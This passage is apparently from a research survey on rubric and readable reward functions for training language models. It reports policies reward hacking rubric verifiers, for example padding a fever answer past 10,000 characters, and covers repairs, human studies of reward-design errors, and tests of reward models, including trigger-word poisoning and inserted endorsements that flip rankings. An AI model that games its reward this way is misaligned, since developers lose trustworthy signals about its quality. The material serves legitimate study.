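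*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributed it less to the missing criteria than to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for failing an essential criterion by earning easy points. After ordinary rubric training, a policy answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters. The answer failed both of the criteria physicians had written for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

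The researchers measured this incentive before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical prompts and scoring them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore earn a substantially higher reward by dropping its main advice and naming one more relevant item.

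Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as the steps of a medical consultation. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the criteria about calling a doctor, taking a temperature and mentioning fluids form one group in the fever example. The response that never mentions a doctor now gets nothing for temperature or fluids, and its reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

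Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others,

value of improving one criterion = weight of its group × probability of meeting all the others in the group

If three criteria each have a weight of 1, improving any one of them has a value of 1 in a plain sum. In a group, improving one has a value of 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if the policy meets each of the other two half the time, and 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. The policy therefore gains most by completing a group it has nearly finished.

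ProRubric also rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends with a condition for failure, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the decision in the answer is right for the patient. Each result for a trained model is an average of three runs.

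| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while limiting the length or changing the weights recovered almost none. This is good evidence that the sum itself does harm. A stronger distance penalty also restored appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy so close to the original model that it hardly learned anything.

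But ProRubric's score of 36.8 is far below the original model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so it rewards extra material, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original. The original's high score is partly due to cautious answers that leave out much of what the coverage criteria require. Even so, two judges who saw no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved the model. Excluding ties, one preferred the original 33% of the time and the other 80%.

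This only partly settles the dispute with Mahmoud and colleagues. Adding up the criteria accounts for some of the damage, but most of it remains after grouping, and missing criteria could explain much of what remains. How much each cause contributes also depends on the subject. Ordinary rubric training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

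These remedies also make the reward harder to read. Giving the verifier the whole list and asking for one overall rating worked as well as ProRubric, and Gunjal and colleagues also found that an overall rating beat a weighted sum. But nobody can see how the verifier arrives at that rating. ProRubric still adds up the groups by a simple rule, but its instructions for writing them call for descriptions that the verifier can judge only by understanding the whole answer. That may well be the right way to judge medical advice, but it leaves more of the judgement to the verifier.

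### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a random part of it at each training step. A policy can learn to open every answer with a tidy list because the list satisfies "well organised" on thousands of prompts. If that criterion counts only half the time, the habit is rewarded less reliably, while a better answer should still score well on the remaining criteria. All the responses in a group are scored on the same criteria, so they can still be compared fairly.

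Researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, to grade them on new questions. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model on the full rubric, its score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then declined while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average Sonnet score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine, to 30.1%, and by 7.0 points in science, to 57.4%.

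Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. The peak scores were similar, at 31.2% and 31.5% in medicine and 67.5% and 69.8% in science. Stopping a full-rubric run at its peak would have given a higher score than dropout's late average in both subjects, if the developer could recognise the peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good.

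Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes dropout less effective. If two criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped 50% of the time, the policy trains without both only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised this to 50% and added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the largest model. Nearly all of these results come from a single run per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. Dropout also cannot add a criterion that the rubric is missing.

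### Repairing a rubric before training

Gaps in a rubric are easier to fix before the policy learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for these gaps. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, and another checks that the flaw is real. A third revises the rubric so that the response loses points, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In a simple example, the rubric requires the capital of France, and the response names Paris but places it in Asia. The revised rubric also requires the correct continent.

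They tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out a flawed response, accuracy was 71.7%, so asking a language model to criticise a rubric is apparently much less useful than making it beat the rubric. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.4 to 4.7.

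Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on the rubrics. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods, though the advantage was sometimes slight. On AlpacaEval, the smallest model had a length-corrected win rate of 24.3% with the repaired rubrics, against 18.2% with unrepaired rubrics and 22.8% with the best competing method. For the strongest model, the corresponding figures were 42.4%, 41.7% and 42.2%. The repaired rubrics did best on every measure that corrected for length or style, which suggests that the models were not just writing longer answers. The researchers call this indirect evidence that repair reduces reward hacking.

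*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) uses a similar method for medical rubrics. When a rubric gives a higher score to the answer that an independent judge considers worse, a language model proposes new criteria. A criterion that rewards something is kept only if the better answer meets it and the worse one does not. The instructions favour these criteria over penalties, because a penalty may forbid only one phrasing of a mistake, while a reward for a specific fact requires the policy to know it. But this also puts more weight on including things, which Mahmoud and colleagues suspect caused the trouble.

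Both repair methods can remove only the flaws that their models detect. If the model that checks the answers favors long or confident answers as much as the verifier does, it will approve the same bad answers, and the rubric will not change.

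## Can people spot a wrong reward function by reading it?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) that people can understand a readable model well and still miss its mistakes. Their four experiments, with 3,800 people in all, were about apartment prices, not rewards, but the results help separate abilities that discussions of readable rewards often conflate. People understand a function if they can say what it will output or what behaviour it will produce, endorse it if they approve of it, and detect an error if they notice where it departs from what people want. A developer who reads a reward function before training needs to detect errors, and neither understanding nor endorsing the function guarantees that.

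### Clear models and missed mistakes

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum, like many readable reward functions, and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model had two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

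In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-feature version, although on average everyone would have done better by copying the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced both too high. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not. For the one with two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates were about equally close to the model's price, but people who saw the weights estimated the real price less accurately. A second experiment with 750 people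 and prices a tenth as high gave similar results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. The disadvantage came back in a fourth experiment, in which 800 people saw the model's prediction first. It essentially disappeared again when a message told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People could apparently correct the model once they noticed what was unusual about the apartment, but seeing the weights made them less likely to notice.

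The researchers themselves had found the traps by reading the weights. They could easily see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. But they were searching for apartments on which the model would fail, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another, so reading a function seems to help people who are looking for its failures more than people who are using it.

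This result applies only partly to reward functions. The participants were laypeople, and the experiments used one kind of model in one domain. Someone who checks a single response's score against a list of contributions, such as ArmoRM's, is in much the same position as the participants. A developer who reads a whole reward function before training is closer to the researchers, and can take more time. But the developer's job is also harder, because nobody can look up the real value of a response, whereas the participants practised on ten apartments (fewer in the later experiments) and learned the real price of each. The developer also has to work out which behaviour will collect the most reward, since a reward function changes what a policy does, while a price model only outputs a price.

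### Knowing the weights and knowing the behaviour

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at MIT have studied how well people understand the reward function of a robot or other agent. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposed four measures, in which people describe the reward in their own words, select its features, state preferences or choose the best demonstration. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman analysed people's results and found that the measures fell into two groups. One group measures feature alignment, which is how closely a person's idea of the features and weights matches the agent's, and the other measures policy alignment, which is how closely the behaviour the person would choose matches what the agent would choose.

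A person can know what a reward function rewards but fail to predict the behavior it will produce. They may know that a robot gains 10 points for collecting a rock and loses 1 for each step through mud, yet not work out that it will cross nine steps of mud to reach the rock. Printing the weights directly helps people understand the rewards, but predicting the robot's behavior also requires some planning.

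*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that when rewards had more features, people understood them less well after an explanation and reported a higher workload. Stating the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, which supports readable rewards over indirect explanations. However, giving people full or nearly full information also increased their workload. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective after direct statements and reduced workload when the reward was complex.

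Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated such groupings automatically by maximising

information kept about the reward − β × information kept about the features

where a larger β gives a simpler description. Suppose a robot crosses four equally common kinds of ground, worth 10, 9, 1 and 0 points. Naming all four takes 2 bits of information. Calling the first two "good, about 9.5" and the others "bad, about 0.5" takes 1 bit, and each reward is then wrong by 0.5. Calling everything "about 5" takes no bits, but the average error is 4.5.

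In experiments with two tasks, descriptions that contained more information, measured in bits, were associated with a higher workload, and descriptions with larger errors were associated with a poorer understanding of the features. Larger errors were also associated with a poorer understanding of the behaviour in a grid-crossing task, but not in a task about collecting coloured samples, where the explanations were harder to take in visually.

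A related experiment suggests that people may need to see more than the reward to understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 non-experts saw bars that broke down an agent's predicted future rewards by type, maps of what the agent was attending to, both, or neither. Only seeing both significantly improved their understanding.

In all these studies, people scored well if they understood the agent's actual reward. Someone who perfectly understood a harmful reward would have scored as well as someone who perfectly understood a good one, even if they didn't notice the harm.

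### Four numbers that experts got wrong

People trained in reinforcement learning can still write a bad reward function, even a very short one. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with such training, most of them graduate students, an hour to set up an agent for a simple game. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water is in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it becomes hungry again on any step when it does not eat. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the agent to be not hungry on as many of 200 steps as possible.

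The reward function consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Giving 1 point whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have stated the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Almost everyone wrote something more elaborate. In the end, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy differed from the intended one in at least one layout of the grid. One participant submitted this:

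| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable. Being neither hungry nor thirsty earns the highest reward, being both earns the lowest, and the participant had explained the choice in roughly those terms.

A rough calculation shows why the agent does better by staying hungry at the water. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on this grid, and the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points walking there. It then eats for about ten steps at 1 point each before thirst returns, and loses about 9 points walking back. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. If it stays at the water, it gets 0.3 on most steps and −1 on the few when it is briefly thirsty, an average of nearly 0.2 per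 step.

Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked. 83% judged how good each state was in itself, while only 30% mentioned how reward adds up over time. One participant who did mention it said that giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function this participant submitted gave 0.5 points for that state. It failed in the way the participant described when the food and water were far apart, though it worked when they were in adjacent corners.

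This study measured how well people write reward functions, not how well they find errors in someone else's. Participants also competed for a bonus based on their agents' performance throughout training, which gave them a reason to prefer rewards that agents learn from quickly. Still, they had written the faulty functions themselves, could read them in full, and could train agents to test them. A reader of a rubric can make a similar mistake by approving each criterion without considering which combination of criteria earns reward most easily.

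### Comparing a reward with an expert's choices

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same game to test whether practitioners could pick the better of two reward functions. They also introduced a measure to help, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how a reward function ranks runs of behaviour with how a person ranks them:

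coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

If a self-driving car's reward function gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, then a reckless driving style that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The four options (a successful trip, staying parked, a crash and reckless driving) make six pairs. The reward ranking matches these people's preferences on the other five pairs, so the coefficient,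 which is the number of matching pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the total, is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Someone who read the values 10, 0 and −50 separately might find them sensible and notice the fault only when comparing the options.

The example also shows a weakness of the coefficient, which counts disagreements but doesn't weight them by how serious they are. A score of 0.67 sounds fairly good for a reward function under which a one-in-ten chance of a crash is acceptable. The coefficient also covers only the runs that someone has ranked. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking runs that differ widely, and found that in this game the coefficients from 12 runs closely tracked those from 1,200.

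Eleven practitioners took part in the study. In every condition they could see both reward functions, a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs and a video of each run.

| What participants also saw | Average share of choices that led to the better policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 65% |
| The coefficient for each reward | 93% |
| The coefficients and a plot comparing the rankings | 95% |

Without the coefficient, 55% of the participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Six participants spent longer on the unaided task and still chose worse. Three others chose perfectly without help, but one of them wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

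The researchers chose pairs because they were easy to misjudge, such as rewards with very different scales, so 65% is not an estimate of how well practitioners judge rewards in general. They also generated the "expert's" ranking from the game's true measure of success, then used the same measure to decide which choices were correct. Real experts make mistakes, so the coefficient would presumably help less with their rankings. But this study comes closer than the others to measuring error detection, and most participants detected errors poorly by reading alone, even though they had the evidence they needed.

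A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a spacecraft. They saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's choice in each pair, this time made by a person, and each clip's total reward under their current weights. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

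The coefficient only summarised information that both groups had, so the summary itself seems to have helped. But the groups were tiny, and the average of 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which suggests that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. The researchers concluded that setting weights by hand is too much work, and then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient.

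### Approving a description that predicts no better

People might be better at checking a description of their own preferences. They have information that outside readers lack, although Hoffman's judges showed that people can misreport what drives their decisions. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct a preference model's conclusions about them as it learned. A language model listed reasons for choosing between options and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The researchers then located each dimension in the numbers that an embedding model uses to represent the options.

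In one experiment, 450 people made 20 choices about which of two actions was more ethical. In another, 449 people made 20 choices about which of two films they would rather watch. For the third or so of each group who never saw the dimensions, a model restricted to the ten named dimensions predicted choices more accurately than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. It was also at least about as accurate as a model using the ten unreadable directions that capture the most variation, so in this case using readable dimensions reduced accuracy little, if at all.

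The other participants saw three of the model's inferences after each choice, for instance that they "love" emotional films. Some could affirm or remove each inference, while others could move it along a five-level scale. The researchers then chose the model's weights to minimise

error on the choices + (λ/2) × (size of the weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the stated preferences)²

where λ discourages large weights and μ sets how much the person's feedback counts. Finally, participants compared a profile of their preferences made with this feedback to one made without it, and rated a prediction from each model. Positive numbers in the last two columns favour the model that used the feedback.

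| Feedback | Subject | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for profile | Difference in rating of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | Dilemmas | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Affirm or remove | Films | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Five-level scale | Dilemmas | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Five-level scale | Films | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

Feedback improved accuracy in three of the four cases, so people can apparently make a model more accurate by reading and editing its inferences. It helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. But when people affirmed or removed inferences about films, accuracy did not improve (the drop of 0.7 points was not statistically significant). They still clearly preferred the resulting profiles and rated the predictions as more accurate.

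Perhaps people liked these profiles because they recognised their own answers in them. Someone who has just confirmed that they love emotional films will naturally approve of a profile that includes this, even if they usually pick comedies. Or the profiles may have captured real tastes that 20 quick choices did not reveal. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the profiles people saw gave more weight to their feedback than did the models Wojtowicz and colleagues used to calculate accuracy. Even so, approval is not a reliable test of accuracy. A developer who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the edits made the film model better at predicting choices.

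The experiment measured endorsement and fit, but not whether people could spot errors. Nobody knew in advance which inferences were wrong, so there is no way to count the wrong ones people removed or the correct ones they removed by mistake.

### Telling people where to look

The warning about odd apartments worked because it directed people's attention to the right place. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, do something similar for a robot that learns a weighted sum from demonstrations and comparisons. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. The robot then learns a misleading weight for the cup's distance from people.

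Their method looks for features that the demonstrations controlled poorly, and a language model picks out those that are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and discards its estimates for the rest. It then asks the person to compare movements that differ in the uncertain features, and explains which features to focus on. When the robot gives this explanation, it interprets the answer with a modified Bradley–Terry formula:

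P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in reward from the uncertain features))

The robot leaves out the other features because it assumes that the person ignores them when answering. In a user study, discarding the unreliable estimates and explaining what to focus on each significantly improved how well the robot recovered the intended reward, and each helped more when combined with the other.

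This use of readability is more promising than giving someone a list of weights and hoping they notice a fault. The person answers a narrow question about behaviour and can see from the feature names what to pay attention to. But the robot can ask only about features on its list. Similarly, only researchers who already knew which apartments the model would get wrong could give the apartment warning.

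## Which tests show whether a readable reward function is right?

People overlook errors when they read a reward function, so developers also need to test it. The right test depends on which claim they are checking. They can check the description's fidelity to the function by changing one quality of a response and seeing whether the score changes as described. They can find influences missing from the description by searching for responses with surprising scores. To check the function's faithfulness to human preferences, they need people to judge the outputs of a policy trained to optimise the function.

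### Changing one quality at a time

If a description of a reward function gives politeness no weight, making an answer politer should not change the answer's score. Developers need to test this by editing answers when a neural network produces the named scores or the whole reward.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts from two responses that a reward model has ranked. GPT-4o finds the words in a response that bear on one of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness or verbosity, and uses them to rewrite the response, making the higher-scoring one worse or the lower-scoring one better. A rewrite that reverses the ranking is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual. In an example about school exams, making the higher-scoring answer vague lowered its reward but left it ahead, while making it encourage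 cheating put it behind. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons that its rewrites reverse.

The method can separate reward models that make the same choice for different reasons. Two small models that differed only in their training data both scored a refusal to reveal private details about a phone number above a response that tried to find them. Making the refusal less assertive or less appropriate in manner was enough to reverse the first model's ranking, while only rewrites for sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's choice has a more trustworthy basis, although an accuracy test would score the two equally.

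Flip rates need careful reading because a tiny edit can reverse a close ranking, while a large one may not reverse a lopsided one. They also miss some errors. If an edit meant to make the better response worse raises its reward instead, the ranking stays the same, so the edit counts as a semifactual, just like an edit with no effect. For a question about betting on dog fights, adding disrespectful language or false information to the better answer raised its reward, which the researchers could see only in the rewards themselves.

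*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates an attribute's average effect on the reward. Comparing the average rewards of long and short answers would not isolate the effect of length, since the long answers may also be more accurate. Having a language model rewrite each answer to a different length is better, but language models change other things as well. For example, GPT-4o corrects typos without being asked.

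RATE therefore rewrites every answer twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back, and ignores the original:

effect = average of (reward of the rewrite with the attribute − reward of the rewrite without it)

Both versions have now been through GPT-4o, so both have lost their typing errors. To test this, Reber and colleagues added errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, a property that should hardly affect the reward. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and still −5.6 when rewritten again to begin with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, but RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly finds no effect. As the researchers added more errors across the whole set of reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the simpler estimates moved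 away from zero.

The proof that RATE works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute. Length may well violate the first assumption, because a model tends to add information when asked to lengthen an answer and to remove some when asked to shorten it. Still, on several leading reward models RATE found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement.

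The same kind of experiment can test plain-language explanations. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model name behaviours that might explain why one response scores higher than another. They then add each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Explainers trained on the results of such tests reached 38–48%. Some failures may come from clumsy edits, but plausible explanations are evidently wrong often enough to need testing.

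For agents that act over many steps, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* contrasts what an agent did with what it could have done instead from the same moment, and shows the average reward of each. The researchers tested whether a second neural network, standing in for a person, could learn from these contrasts to predict the rewards of new behaviour. Its predictions improved but remained imperfect. This is a demanding standard for any description of a reward function, since a reader who understands the function should be able to predict scores they haven't seen.

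### Intervening inside the reward model

The library *reward-lens* applies similar tests to a reward model's internal parts. The two models it examined, ArmoRM and an open model from the company Skywork, each have 32 layers with two parts per layer. Each part adds a list of numbers to a running total, and for Skywork's model the reward is a weighted sum of the final total. It therefore divides exactly into contributions:

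reward = contribution of the input + contributions of the 64 parts + a constant

Calculating these contributions is called attribution. The library can also intervene on the network through activation patching. This replaces one part's output for the better response with its output for the worse one, reruns the rest of the network, and records how much the reward changes.

The two methods disagreed about which of the 64 parts matter. The rank correlation between them, which would be 1 for identical rankings, averaged −0.256 for Skywork's model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one comparison about helpfulness, a part of Skywork's last layer had the largest contribution, 5.60, but patching it changed almost nothing. Patching the corresponding part of the first layer changed the reward by 30.31, though its own contribution was unremarkable. Patching an early part can have a large effect because every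 later part uses its output, and other parts may make up for the loss of a late one. With only three comparisons per model, the exact correlations mean little, but the disagreement is clear.

Interventions can also mislead when the direction being changed is mislabeled. The library finds internal directions for concepts by contrasting examples, then adds each direction to the running total. In Skywork's model, adding a unit of "confidence" raised the reward by 0.77, and adding a unit of "hedging" raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so these directions probably share something else, perhaps the general quality of the better examples. The experiment showed that the directions affect the reward, but not that their labels are correct.

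### Searching for what the description leaves out

A developer can test only the qualities they think of. Searching for extreme scores may reveal others.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some models had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens and others 256,000. One model scored "LOVE" highest, while another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code. The second model also scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists".

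Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with 1.8 million choices that visitors to a website had made between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between the models and the visitors was 0.29, so, ignoring ties, they ordered about 64% of pairs the same way. "Black people" ranked about 203rd of some 7,500 items in the human ranking but 6,591st in the models' average ranking. The researchers suspect that training against harmful content caused this, because terms for such groups appear disproportionately in rejected responses. They also found that many of the models gave higher scores to more common words, even after accounting for how positive the words were.

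Few developers would have thought to list word frequency, and named scores would not have revealed these oddities either. ArmoRM, one of the ten models, ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* highest, which nobody could have predicted from the names of its 19 scores. However, one-word answers are unlike most of what a policy writes, and the website's visitors are not a representative sample of people.

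*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searches near ordinary responses. It starts with pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and looks for changes that reverse the ranking but should not change a person's preference. In the first search, GPT-4o repeatedly rephrases the words that most influence the reward. The second adds a warning to the better answer and an endorsement, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users", to the worse one. The third tests a model trained on deliberately poisoned data by inserting a trigger word into the prompt. The table gives the share of correct rankings that each search reversed, as a range across four reward models for the first two.

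| Change | Dialogues about harmful topics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 31–53% | 28–64% |
| Warning and endorsement | 27–76% | 24–99% |
| Trigger word (poisoned model only) | 92.5% | 96.9% |

These rates measure how often a deliberate search finds a reversal, so they don't estimate how often ordinary rewording would cause one. They also assume that people still prefer the same answer after the rewording. In one published example, a serious reply about drinking is reworded to begin "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", and some people would reasonably like it less. But a policy in training also produces many wordings and keeps those that score well, so it might find such weaknesses.

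Once a search has found an unwanted influence, researchers can check its importance by removing it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, made 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted with headings, bold type and lists and the other in plain text. They used existing sparse autoencoders to find the ten features that the formatting activated most strongly and consistently, then set those features to zero while the reward model scored new answers. They also tried subtracting the whole average difference between formatted and plain answers from the model's internal numbers. Averaged over six reward models, the percentages of correct choices were:

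| Version of the reward model | Better answer has better formatting | Same formatting | Worse answer has better formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten features removed | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Whole difference removed | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

Removing ten features improved the models' accuracy where formatting had misled them and lowered it slightly where formatting had helped, as expected if those features encode formatting. The middle column, which is the control, hardly changed when Sun and colleagues removed the ten features, but it fell almost to chance when they removed the whole difference, which evidently also contained information about quality. The repair is far from complete, since the first and last columns still differ by nearly 30 points, and all three should be about equal if presentation no longer mattered.

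### Comparing the function with what people want

A reward model's sensitivity to a quality is a fault only if people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used RATE's method to make matched pairs of answers to questions from Chatbot Arena, then compared reward models' choices with people's. Miscalibration, a measure of how far the two differed, was above 50% for vague answers and for jargon but only about 15% for structured answers. Reward models and people favored lists and headings to a similar extent, so a developer who removed that sensitivity because it looked superficial could make the reward function less faithful to human preferences.

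Results on matched pairs are still weak evidence about outputs unlike those in the test, so the developer should optimise outputs for the function's reward and ask people to judge them. A quick way to start is best-of-N sampling, in which the starting model writes, say, 64 responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Training a policy is slower but optimises more strongly. People then compare the optimised outputs with the starting model's, without seeing the scores or the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges reversed their verdict when they put the rubric aside, so judging by the function's own criteria would not show whether people actually prefer the optimised outputs.

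Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring several features of the trained policy's outputs, together with their true quality, is enough to distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or moves the bias elsewhere. They recommend using at least two reference policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found the necessary evidence reported for none of them. Their guarantee covers only the measured features, and in practice human judgements have to stand in for true quality.

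#### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Researchers can also compare a reward function directly with a better one. Gleave and colleagues proposed a way to do this, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first puts both functions into a standard form that removes potential shaping, the shifting of reward between earlier and later steps. Then it calculates the correlation ρ between their rewards. As *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes it out,

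distance = √(1 − ρ) / √2

The distance is 0 if the standardised rewards rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exactly opposed. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that multiplying a function by a positive number, adding a constant or shaping it doesn't affect the distance, because the best policy stays the same. The two functions for the robot in the left room therefore have a distance of 0, even though they read very differently, with one rewarding leaving and the other rewarding entering and penalising leaving.

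In experiments by Gleave and colleagues, a learned reward function's distance from the true reward predicted how well policies trained on it performed, even in new environments. Measuring this distance requires the true reward, or at least a reference that one trusts more than the function being tested. Experimenters write the true reward themselves in a simulation, but nobody has written one for helpful conversation, so a developer who measures the distance between a readable function and an opaque reward model learns only that the two disagree. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient doesn't need a reference reward function because it uses a person's ranking of behaviour instead.

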